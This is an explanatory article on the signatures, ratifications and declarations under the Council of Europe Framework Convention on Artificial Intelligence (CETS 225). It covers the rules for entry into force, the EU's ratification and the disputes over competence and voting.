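# Signatures and ratifications of the Council of Europe AI Framework Convention (CETS 225)

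## What the treaty is and how its ratification chart works

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on how governments and companies develop and use AI. Its full title also refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, whose best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, which is not a member. Its members include all 27 EU states and others such as Norway, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Lawyers often cite it by its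 number in the Council of Europe Treaty Series, CETS 225.

The Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each state that joins to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It lists principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have enough information to contest a decision, and an authority to complain to. Governments must also assess risks, consider whether to ban some uses, and have an independent body to oversee compliance. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them; for other companies, a state has more choice in how it meets them and must declare its choice. The treaty does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national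 security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty does cover ordinary policing, and existing laws may be enough to comply with it. A state could therefore in principle ratify without passing any new law on AI.

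### What the chart records

The Secretary General of the Council of Europe is the Convention's depositary, who keeps the original text and every document that states lodge under it. The Council's Treaty Office does the daily work, including maintaining the official chart of signatures and ratifications. For each state, and for the EU, the chart gives the dates of signature, ratification and entry into force, along with any declarations and reservations. A blank means the step has not happened. At the end of November 2026, the chart listed 21 signatures, two ratifications and no dates of entry into force.

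The Treaty Office updates its website after each act and notifies governments by the end of the week, according to the Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020). Copies kept elsewhere can lag. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* correctly showed one ratification, by the EU. That count became outdated on 28 October, when Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Readers can use these monthly lists to check quickly whether an older copy of the chart is still current.

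### From signature to ratification

Bosnia and Herzegovina also illustrates the steps. On 12 June 2025 its government approved the basis for joining and authorised the Minister for Human Rights and Refugees to sign, the news agency FENA reported in *BiH to join Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government also told the minister's department to send the papers to the foreign ministry after signing so that ratification could begin, according to the Council of Ministers' notice, *Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025). The country signed on 9 December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025), and ratified a little under eleven months later.

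The signing is a short appointment with the Secretary General or a deputy. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without separate authorisation. Anyone else, typically an ambassador, needs "full powers", a document from one of those three authorising the person to sign, and hands over the original at the appointment. Every signatory signs the treaty and a certificate of signature. The Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009) describes this procedure.

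National law governs how a state ratifies the treaty after signing it. In most countries the government needs parliament's consent, and officials may first have to work out whether existing law meets the treaty's requirements. There is no deadline, so a state may ratify years after signing, or never. Some states sign and ratify other Council of Europe treaties on the same day.

Once the government has domestic approval, it draws up an instrument of ratification, a formal document in which the state consents to be bound by the treaty. Some countries call theirs an instrument of acceptance or approval, depending on their own procedures, but the effect is the same. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign it, and the state can then deliver it in Strasbourg or post it. The Treaty Office checks that the instrument is valid and includes any compulsory declaration, and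 it may delay registration if a declaration is missing. The chart gives the date on which the Secretary General or the Treaty Office receives the original. So even after a national parliament votes for ratification, the chart doesn't change until the government deposits its instrument.

### What a signature obliges a state to do

A signature does not bind a state to the treaty's duties, but it does create one obligation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules on treaties. Under Article 18, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The same obligation applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, as long as the wait is not "unduly delayed". Kritsiotis quotes both parts in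 full in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*.

It is unclear how much this obligation requires in practice. Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call it relatively vague and note that the article does not settle when a state breaches it or what follows from a breach. It probably requires little of states that have signed the AI Convention but not ratified it. The convention's stated purpose is to make activities involving AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves the means largely to each government. A signatory that passes no law and sets up no oversight body has not carried out the treaty, but it has not yet promised to, and failing to carry out the treaty is different from defeating its purpose. A clear breach might take something like a deliberate programme of AI-driven repression,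 which other human rights treaties would usually forbid anyway.

The chart's columns correspond to three legal positions. A signatory has signed the treaty, whether or not it has also consented to be bound by it. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a contracting state as one that has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force. A Party has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it, so the treaty's duties apply to it. In November 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina was a contracting state, the EU was in the equivalent position for an international organisation, and the AI Convention had no Parties.

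Official websites use "Party" more loosely. The Dutch government lists every name under the heading "Party", although nearly all of them had only signed, and the Council of Europe's introductory page on the Convention has listed the EU under "Parties". That label was premature by the definition in the Council of Europe's own treaty glossary. The date of entry into force shows more reliably than the heading who is a Party.

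### When the treaty enters into force

Article 30(3) requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

If the ratification that completes both conditions reaches Strasbourg on 10 February 2027, the three-month period ends on 10 May 2027. The Convention then begins to bind everyone who has ratified by 10 February on the first day of the following month, 1 June 2027. Any other day in February would give the same result, because the rule rounds up to the start of a month. The wait is therefore about three months at least and four at most. Other Council of Europe treaties work the same way. Fiji ratified a convention on tax co-operation on 26 January 2026 and it entered into force for Fiji on 1 May, according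 to the Council of Europe's *Latest Conventions*.

Five ratifications bring the Convention into force only if at least three come from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards the three, even though all of its own members belong to the Council. If the EU, Canada, Japan, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Norway had ratified, for example, only the last two are member states, so the three-month waiting period would not start until another member state, such as Iceland, deposited its instrument of ratification. In November 2026, the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified, so the treaty needed three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states.

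Under Article 30(4), each signatory that ratifies later gets its own entry-into-force date, calculated the same way from the day of deposit. If the treaty were in force from 1 June 2027 and a signatory ratified on 20 September 2027, that signatory would become a Party on 1 January 2028. Once the treaty is in force, the last column of the chart will probably show different dates for different Parties.

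### Who may join

Article 30(1) opens the Convention to 58 possible signatories. They are the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and the eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting: Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Any of them may sign at any time without an invitation.

Every other country, including Brazil, India and South Korea, can join only by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but needs no earlier signature. Accession is not yet possible, because Article 31 lets the Committee of Ministers invite other states only after the treaty has entered into force. The five ratifications needed to bring it into force must therefore come from the 58 eligible signatories. An invitation requires a two-thirds majority in the Committee and the unanimous consent of the Parties,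 so a single Party can block it. According to a Council of Europe note (2025), the interested state usually writes to the Secretary General, the secretariat consults the member states and the Parties from outside the organisation, and the Committee then decides. An invitation lapses after five years.

### What begins on that date

When the treaty enters into force, its duties become binding on the signatories that have ratified it. The other signatories still have only the obligation under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

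Entry into force also creates the treaty's supervisory body, the Conference of the Parties, made up of the Parties' representatives. It can discuss problems in applying the treaty, including the effects of reservations and declarations, propose amendments, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. Each Party must report to the Conference on what it has done, covering both the public and private sectors, within two years of becoming a Party and periodically after that. With entry into force on 1 June 2027, the rules would be due by 1 June 2028 and the first Parties' reports by 1 June 2029. The state in the earlier example, a Party from 1 January 2028, would have until the start of 2030 to submit its first report.

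Supervision under the Convention is fairly light. There is no timetable for meetings of the Conference of the Parties. The Secretary General calls one when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for it. The explanatory report describes the Conference's recommendations as not legally binding, though Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Convention creates no court and leaves Parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. Supervision therefore depends largely on the domestic oversight bodies that each Party must have, and on whether governments take one another's reports seriously. The early Parties will have disproportionate influence because they write the rules of procedure and decide what a report must contain. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference's work, while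 the Council's ordinary budget covers the member states' share.

### Reservations and withdrawal

A reservation is a statement by which a country excludes or changes some of a treaty's effect for itself. Articles 33 and 34 allow only one kind, for federal countries. Because a federation's central government may have no constitutional power to make its states or provinces legislate, the country may reserve the right to take on the treaty's obligations only so far as its division of powers permits. The Convention still applies to the central government, which must also pass the relevant provisions on to the states or provinces with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. This reservation could leave a large gap in the treaty's coverage where the states or provinces do much of the regulating.

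A state may make the reservation only when it signs or when it deposits its instrument. The Treaty Office's general guidance is that a state that makes a reservation on signing must confirm it on ratifying, and may later narrow it but not widen it. Declarations are more flexible, and a Party may amend the one on private companies at any time. Reservations and declarations are easy to confuse on a chart. The Dutch page puts both in one column, so a "yes" there may mean only a declaration.

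Under Article 35, any Party may denounce the Convention at any time by notifying the Secretary General, without giving a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a Party that gave notice on 10 February would remain bound until 1 June. A state that has only signed can instead end its obligation under the Vienna Convention by making clear that it will not join.

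## The signatories and their declarations

By early December 2026, the Convention had 21 signatories, two of which had ratified it. The table below follows the Dutch government's copy of the chart as it stood on 23 October 2026. It also includes Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October, taken from the Council of Europe's list of changes for that month. The Council of Europe's November list had no entry for the Convention by the 26th, and the front page of its treaty website had none on 2 December.

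| Signatory | Type | Signed | Ratified | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| European Union | EU | 5 Sep 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies the principles to companies through the AI Act; territorial scope |
| Georgia | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| Iceland | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| Israel | Non-member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
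| Moldova | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| Norway | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | Applies the principles to companies |
| San Marino | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| United Kingdom | Member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| United States | Non-member state | 5 Sep 2024 | – | None |
| Montenegro | Member state | 5 Nov 2024 | – | None |
| Canada | Non-member state | 11 Feb 2025 | – | None |
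| Japan | Non-member state | 11 Feb 2025 | – | None |
| Liechtenstein | Member state | 27 Feb 2025 | – | None |
| Switzerland | Member state | 27 Mar 2025 | – | None |
| Ukraine | Member state | 15 May 2025 | – | Other measures for companies; excludes occupied territory |
| Uruguay | Non-member state | 2 Sep 2025 | – | None |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Member state | 9 Dec 2025 | 28 Oct 2026 | None at signing |
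| Armenia | Member state | 27 Jan 2026 | – | None |
| North Macedonia | Member state | 8 May 2026 | – | None |
| Albania | Member state | 15 Jun 2026 | – | None |

Fifteen of the 21 are member states of the Council of Europe, five are non-member states and the last is the EU.

### The order of signing

The first ten signatories signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. They were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Montenegro became the eleventh two months later. Canada and Japan signed on the same day in February 2025, Liechtenstein and Switzerland within the next seven weeks, and Ukraine in May. Uruguay, still the only Latin American signatory, signed in September.

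The convention received 11 signatures in 2024 and seven in 2025. The last of these, by Bosnia and Herzegovina in December, brought the total to 18 (Council of Europe, 2025). Armenia, North Macedonia and then Albania signed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no one has signed since.

The exact dates probably depended more on the diplomatic calendar than on AI policy. Albania signed two other treaties on the same day as this one, according to the Council of Europe's June list, and Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified three treaties together. According to the Council of Europe's *Projet de rapport de réunion* (2026), North Macedonia's representative told a committee in April 2026 that the country would hold a signing ceremony during the Secretary General's upcoming visit. It signed about three weeks after that meeting.

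### Who has not signed

Thirty-seven of the 58 possible signatories have not signed. Twenty-seven of them are the EU member states, which leave this treaty to the EU because it has exclusive external competence. The other ten are four Council of Europe member states (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey) and six non-member states that helped draft the text (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru). If the EU member states do not sign, the treaty can have at most 31 signatories.

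At least three of the four missing member states have been active on other Council of Europe treaties. In 2026 Turkey signed an anti-doping protocol (according to the Council of Europe's January list), Azerbaijan ratified a convention on organ trafficking, and Monaco signed one on match-fixing. Turkey also has a seat on the bureau of the committee that promotes the AI Convention. The record doesn't show whether the missing states' governments object to the text or simply haven't got round to it.

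The absence of the EU member states makes the total look lower. A convention creating a claims commission for Ukraine gained 35 signatures on 16 December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's list for that month, and 22 of them came from EU member states. The other 13 are not many more than the ten that the AI Convention gained in Vilnius.

Egypt and South Korea, which could join only by accession, have also shown some interest. Both applied for observer status on the same Council of Europe committee, and at the April 2026 meeting both called the Convention a valuable international reference.

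### The choice on private companies

Most of the declarations concern Article 3(1)(b), which deals with companies acting on their own behalf. Article 3(1)(a) already applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies working for them. For example, subparagraph (a) covers a company's work when a city hires it to screen benefit claims with an AI system, while subparagraph (b) applies when a bank uses a similar system to screen its own loan applicants.

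Under subparagraph (b), every Party must address the risks that such companies' AI systems create, in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It has two ways to do so, and it must declare which one it will use:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to companies. These chapters contain the general duties to protect human rights and democratic processes, the principles, the rules on remedies and risk assessment, and provisions on matters such as discrimination and children's rights.
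- It can take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these need not include new legislation and can be administrative or voluntary.

In the bank example, a state that chose the first option would have to make sure that applicants whose rights the system significantly affected could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to an authority. A state that chose the second might rely on existing discrimination law, guidance from the banking regulator or a voluntary code. It would have to show that these measures dealt with the risks, and its other human rights obligations would still apply.

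Under either option, a Party must still report to the Conference of the Parties and have an oversight body, because those duties are in Chapter VII.

### The three declarations on file

Norway made its one-sentence declaration when it signed in Vilnius. Norway undertakes to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors". The declaration contains no conditions and names no law or regulator, which makes it the broadest commitment of the three but leaves open how Norway will carry it out.

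The EU signed on the same day without a declaration and lodged two declarations when it ratified in May 2026. In the first, it undertakes to apply the same chapters to companies by implementing the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and adds that other EU law may contribute. This is more informative than Norway's declaration because anyone can look up what the AI Act requires of a company.

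The EU's wording is also narrower than Norway's. It covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, whereas the Convention covers a system's whole life from design onwards. The difference may be small in practice, since the Convention largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. But the declaration seems to exclude systems that a company builds in the EU and supplies only to customers elsewhere. Because the declaration relies on one statute, weakening the AI Act would also reduce what the EU does for the Convention, even if the declaration stayed the same. Other Parties could then question whether the EU was still meeting its obligations.

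The EU's second declaration limits the Convention, within the EU's competence, to the territories where the EU treaties apply. These include the French island of Réunion but not the Faroe Islands.

Ukraine is the only signatory to have chosen "other appropriate measures" in its declaration, which it made when it signed in May 2025. Most of the declaration repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b), and it does not specify the measures, the body that will take them or a date. Ukraine may have left itself room to write its AI rules later, and it could still pass a strict law on companies under this option.

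Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply to the territory that Russia occupies. The exclusion lasts until Russia's armed aggression ends completely and Ukraine restores its territorial integrity, control of its border and constitutional order in the area. The practical reason is that Ukraine cannot supervise AI systems or hear complaints in places it does not control.

Norway and Ukraine have not ratified the convention, so their declarations are so far statements of intention. The EU made its declarations when it consented to be bound, and they will take effect when the treaty does.

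### Why the other signatories may be silent

On 23 October 2026, the other 18 signatories had no declaration on file. The Dutch government's change log has an explicit "No" for seven of them, from Liechtenstein to Albania. The "No" means only that they lodged no declaration when they signed, not that they rejected the first option or chose the second.

Timing is the most likely explanation for the missing declarations. A signatory may make the declaration either when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, and the EU deposited its instrument 20 months after signing. An early declaration has little legal value because the signatory is not yet bound by the duties it describes. A government may also need to review its existing laws before it knows which option it can honour. Moldova, Canada and Israel reported in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification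 and adapt their national frameworks, but none of the three had made a declaration by October.

Some governments may also have political reasons for waiting to declare. Declaring for the first option could commit a government to a dispute with its own companies before parliament has seen the treaty, while declaring for the second invites criticism from campaigners. This is a guess, and timing alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

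The declaration is compulsory at ratification, so Bosnia and Herzegovina had to make its choice by 28 October, when it ratified. The Council of Europe's monthly lists cover signatures and ratifications but not declarations. The May list, for example, includes the EU's ratification but neither of its declarations. The Dutch copy did not include those declarations until 10 June, nearly four weeks after the ratification. The place to look for Bosnia and Herzegovina's choice is therefore the declarations section of the Treaty Office's website.

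### The objection to giving states a choice

Civil-society groups objected to this arrangement during the negotiations and wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and companies equally. Companies build most AI systems and use many of those that affect people's jobs, credit and access to information, so a state that chose voluntary measures might leave out much of what the treaty was supposed to address. People's protection would also depend on which option their government chose.

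According to the explanatory report, every Party has a binding duty to address risks from companies, and only the means can vary. The drafters required a public declaration for legal certainty. If a state did not apply the treaty's principles to companies, they expected it to develop its approach over time.

The declarations so far partly support both sides. Norway and the EU, which together account for 28 countries, both chose to apply the principles, so the option of weaker measures has not led to a general retreat. But the EU had already passed the AI Act when it signed, so applying the principles probably required little change. The choice is harder for signatories without a comparable general law on AI, especially the United States, which is home to many of the largest developers and has not declared either way.

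The drafters' answer looks weaker on legal certainty. Ukraine has met the requirement to declare, but a company or citizen reading its declaration learns only that the government will take appropriate measures. Even Norway's much stronger commitment does not identify the rules that companies will have to follow. A declaration reliably shows which option a state has chosen, but not necessarily what the state will do, which may not be known until the Parties' first reports. The critics' main fear, that major AI-producing countries will choose the second option and do little under it, remains untested.

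### Errors in other accounts

Several published accounts of the Convention's status are wrong. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) announced that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the UK, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The UK and Norway had signed but not ratified, and France had done neither. The EU was the first to ratify, in May 2026. Entry into force in November 2025 would have required a fifth ratification in July 2025.

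France had still not signed the convention by December 2026. The Council of Europe's list for September 2026 shows that France signed three other Council of Europe treaties on the 18th, which may add to the confusion for anyone skimming the lists.

AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* makes a different mistake, referring to "50+ other signatories" in addition to the EU's 27 member states. The EU member states have not signed individually, and only 31 other signatories are possible before accession opens. The "50+" figure may come from the 57 countries that took part in drafting the treaty. A signature alone also would not require a country to bring its laws into line with the treaty.

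Montenegro signed in Strasbourg on 5 November 2024, two months after the Vilnius signing, when its foreign minister, Ervin Ibrahimović, met the Secretary General, according to Alain Berset's *Montenegro signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Some lists wrongly include it among the Vilnius signatories, giving eleven names instead of ten.

The claim that "all G7 members" have signed is more defensible, but it depends on counting the EU's signature for France, Germany and Italy, which did not sign individually. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed for themselves. The EU's ratification also covers France, Germany and Italy, but the other four G7 countries have yet to ratify.

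## The European Union's ratification

The EU was the first signatory to ratify the Convention, a little over 20 months after signing it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated the text and proposed that the EU sign and later ratify it. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 EU governments vote, authorised both steps. This Council is separate from the Council of Europe. The European Parliament had to consent before the EU could ratify. EU documents usually call ratification "conclusion".

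### From the mandate to the deposit

On 21 November 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate the Convention. The EU adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, and the Commission proposed signing the Convention on 26 June.

EU governments voted on that proposal in writing. The vote closed on the evening of 28 August 2024, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The published result does not name the three. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU at the ceremony in Vilnius on 5 September, Eunews reported.

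The signing itself caused a minor dispute. Article 2 of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing* (2024) instructs the Commission to ensure that the signing takes place. The Commission objected that, under a Court of Justice judgment of April 2024, arranging the signing of agreements outside foreign and security policy is its own prerogative, so the Council had no power to lay down rules about it.

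On 3 June 2025 the European Commission proposed ratification. A working party of government officials examined the draft at two meetings and asked for no changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). They probably asked for none because the draft repeated, almost word for word, the passages on voting rights and national security that governments had added to the signing decision a year earlier. Neither passage was in the draft decision in the Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). On 28 July 2025 every government voted to request Parliament's consent.

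The European Parliament could approve or reject the ratification but not amend the treaty. Its committees on the internal market and civil liberties recommended approval by 77 votes to 19, with eight abstentions, on 27 January 2026. José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members responsible, argued in Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) that the Convention would anchor the AI Act in an internationally recognised legal framework. They regarded the treaty as a baseline that EU law already exceeded. For example, the AI Act explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Convention does not.

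The full Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that all voting members of the centre-right, socialist, liberal and green groups were in favour. Most of the votes against came from two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe (56) and Europe of Sovereign Nations (25). The European Conservatives and Reformists mostly abstained, with 63 of the 74 abstentions.

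Foreign ministers adopted Council Decision 2026/1080 in Luxembourg on 21 April 2026. It was item 32 on a list of measures that ministers approve together without debate (Council of the EU, 2026). The EU's Official Journal published the decision on 13 May. On 15 May, the EU deposited its instrument in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, during a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). The date of ratification on the chart is the date of this deposit. News reports from March or April that the EU had "approved" the Convention refer to earlier steps.

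The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) has four short articles. They approve the Convention and the EU's declarations, set the date the decision takes effect, and require the EU to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU therefore planned no new legislation for the Convention. The passages on competence, national security and votes are in the recitals, a preamble that explains the decision but is not binding on its own.

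### Why only the EU joined

EU member states can normally join treaties themselves, but not where the EU has exclusive external competence. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main founding treaties, gives the EU this competence in several situations. The relevant one here is when concluding a treaty "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

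The purpose is to keep EU rules uniform. If Spain joined the Convention by itself, and the Conference of the Parties later recommended a reading of the transparency duty that went further than the AI Act, Spain would be under pressure to require more of companies than the Act does. The Act is supposed to apply equally in all 27 EU countries.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sets out the argument for the AI Convention. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a treaty may affect common rules if EU law already covers its area to a large extent. The Commission therefore compared the Convention with the AI Act:

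- Both apply in principle to public authorities and private companies.
- Both exclude national security, military activities and research, with some differences in wording.
- Both base their definition of an AI system on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.
- Both require risk assessment, transparency, a way to complain and public oversight.

The Commission concluded from this overlap that joining the Convention could affect the AI Act, and that only the EU could therefore join. This argument holds even if the two texts do not conflict now, because they cover much of the same ground and later interpretations or amendments of the treaty could conflict with the EU rules.

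EU governments accepted the Commission's conclusion but changed the reasoning. In its 2024 draft, the Commission had written that the scope of the Convention coincided with that of the AI Act and other EU law. The governments wrote that they coincide "to a large extent" and named the other laws, including those on discrimination, personal data, online platforms, political advertising and product liability. Their version is easier to defend because the AI Act does not cover everything in the Convention, such as the duty to protect democratic processes, for which the Commission relied partly on the EU's rules for online platforms.

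A "mixed" agreement, which the EU and its member states join together, usually needs ratification in every EU country as well. The EU-only route avoided that. The Commission also based the proposal on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market provision behind most of the AI Act, which let the governments decide by qualified majority, so no single government could veto it.

The treaty will bind EU member states even if they do not join it themselves, because Article 216(2) TFEU makes agreements that the EU concludes binding on its member states as well as its institutions. But the EU, as the Party, will write the reports and answer to the other Parties.

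### The objections from Portugal and Italy

Portugal disputed the claim of exclusive competence in a statement attached to the August 2024 vote. It argued that EU countries have never given the EU power over national security, which the Treaty on European Union leaves to each of them. The Convention does not fully exclude national security, since activities in that area must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Portugal concluded that the Convention touches on matters of shared competence, particularly those that the AI Act excludes.

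Italy took a similar position when the governments asked for Parliament's consent, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). It voted in favour but saw reasons to treat the competence as concurrent, meaning held by both the EU and its member states. It cited national security and the fact that the AI Act needs national legislation before it can work fully.

Portugal is right about the Convention's wording, but it is less clear that this makes the competence shared. Under the Commission's test, EU law only has to cover most of a treaty's area, and the condition on national security mainly refers to obligations that states already have. Portugal could answer that EU law has no role in this part of the treaty, so wide coverage elsewhere is irrelevant. The disagreement is over whether to judge the treaty as a whole or to consider separately what the EU cannot regulate.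 Italy's point about national legislation seems weaker, since many EU regulations rely on national laws to appoint authorities and set penalties.

In the decision's recitals, the governments repeated that national security is the sole responsibility of each EU member state and instructed the Commission not to discuss it or take any position on it at the Conference of the Parties. This protects national governments from the Commission, but it also means that the Commission would have to stay silent if another Party asked whether European intelligence services were using AI in line with human rights law. The EU member states would not be Parties themselves, although each may send one representative with the EU delegation.

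The boundary may also be hard to apply. The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for national security, while the Convention's exception covers any activity related to protecting national security interests. A face-recognition system that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police could fall under the AI Act and also partly within the Convention's exception.

Governments also tried to avoid setting a precedent. Under another recital, the EU must reassess the division of competence for every future treaty on AI and for any amendment to this one. Portugal and Italy could therefore raise the issue again if the Parties amend the Convention.

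### The dispute over 27 votes

The decision to keep EU member states out created a voting problem. Each of the Council of Europe's 46 member states has one vote in its Committee of Ministers, and the EU has none, according to a Commission *Explanatory Memorandum* on a separate Council of Europe text. EU countries therefore have 27 of the 46 votes there, but they could end up sharing a single vote in the Conference of the Parties.

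Article 23 of the Convention does not allocate votes in the Conference and leaves it to adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each of its member states. The table shows how much difference this could make if every other Party had one vote and the EU member states did not become Parties themselves.

| Parties | EU share with 27 votes | EU share with one vote |
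|---|---|---|
| The EU and four others, the minimum for entry into force | 27 of 31 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All 21 current signatories | 27 of 47 (57%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| The EU and all 30 other possible signatories | 27 of 57 (47%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

The EU could outvote all the other current signatories combined if it had 27 votes, one for each member state, but a single vote would give it the same say as San Marino.

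EU governments also wrote that if the EU fails to get its 27 votes, the Commission "should propose" that the EU allow its member states to join the Convention alongside it. Article 2(1) TFEU lets the EU authorise this even where its competence is exclusive. The EU documents describe the member states as acceding, but under the Convention's own rules they would sign and ratify, without needing an invitation, because they are members of the Council of Europe.

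The Commission was reluctant to promise this in 2024. In its statement on the signing decision, it committed to seeking 27 votes and, if that failed, to considering "other appropriate courses of action". It added that the decision should not interfere with its right of initiative, which is its power to decide what to propose.

France wanted a firmer commitment and, in its own statement, insisted that the Commission follow both steps. It warned that if the EU got neither the 27 votes nor membership for its states, France would consider the EU's general interest poorly defended and examine "all appropriate steps", which it did not specify. Because the Commission would cast all 27 votes if the EU got them, France also wanted governments to have regular information and enough time to negotiate positions, which the Commission would have to reflect faithfully. Italy repeated the demand for both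 steps in 2025.

By then the Commission had moved closer to the governments' position. In the explanation attached to its June 2025 proposal, it said it "will propose" letting EU member states join if the 27 votes cannot be obtained. But the promise still appears only in a recital of the final decision, so if the Commission changed its mind, France would have more of a political argument than a legal one.

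Any Party can block the EU's request, because the rules require consensus. Smaller Parties may see little point in meetings where one member has a majority. The EU has some leverage, though, because it can also withhold its agreement. If its request is refused, its 27 member states might also become Parties, with the same number of votes between them. The Parties could also decide by consensus, which would make the number of votes much less important.

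The number of votes the EU gets probably matters less than the statements suggest. The Committee of Ministers approves amendments, and EU countries already have 27 votes there. No amendment takes effect until every Party accepts it, and inviting a new country also needs the consent of every Party, so the EU will have a veto on both however many votes it has. Having 27 votes would matter mainly for non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty and for decisions on matters such as the format of reports.

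### The ratifications still needed

After the EU ratified, the Convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. At least three had to come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU does not count as one. Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October left three more needed, at least two of them from member states.

With the 27 EU countries not joining individually, only the other 19 members of the Council of Europe can help meet the member-state condition. Fifteen of them have signed. Apart from Bosnia and Herzegovina, they are Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey could also help meet it, but would have to sign first.

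The third missing ratification can come from any of these countries or from a non-member state that helped draft the treaty. But even if all five non-member signatories ratified, the Convention would not enter into force, because only one of its seven ratifications would be from a member state.

EU-only membership has therefore made entry into force harder in one respect. If EU member states could also join, any two of them could now supply the missing ratifications from Council of Europe member states. Admitting them in response to the voting dispute would probably come too late to help, since the Parties will negotiate the voting rules only after the treaty is in force. However, a mixed agreement might have delayed the EU's own ratification while national parliaments considered it.

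The Convention can now enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if the three missing instruments are all deposited by the end of December 2026. There is no indication on the record that three governments are about to deposit them at once.

### Why the treaty does not yet bind the EU

The EU has consented to be bound by the Convention, but it will become a Party only when the Convention enters into force. Bosnia and Herzegovina will become a Party on the same day, as will the countries whose ratifications complete the conditions for entry into force.

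EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of legislation, marks Decision 2026/1080 as "In force". The label applies to the EU's internal decision, which took effect on 21 April 2026, not to the Convention.

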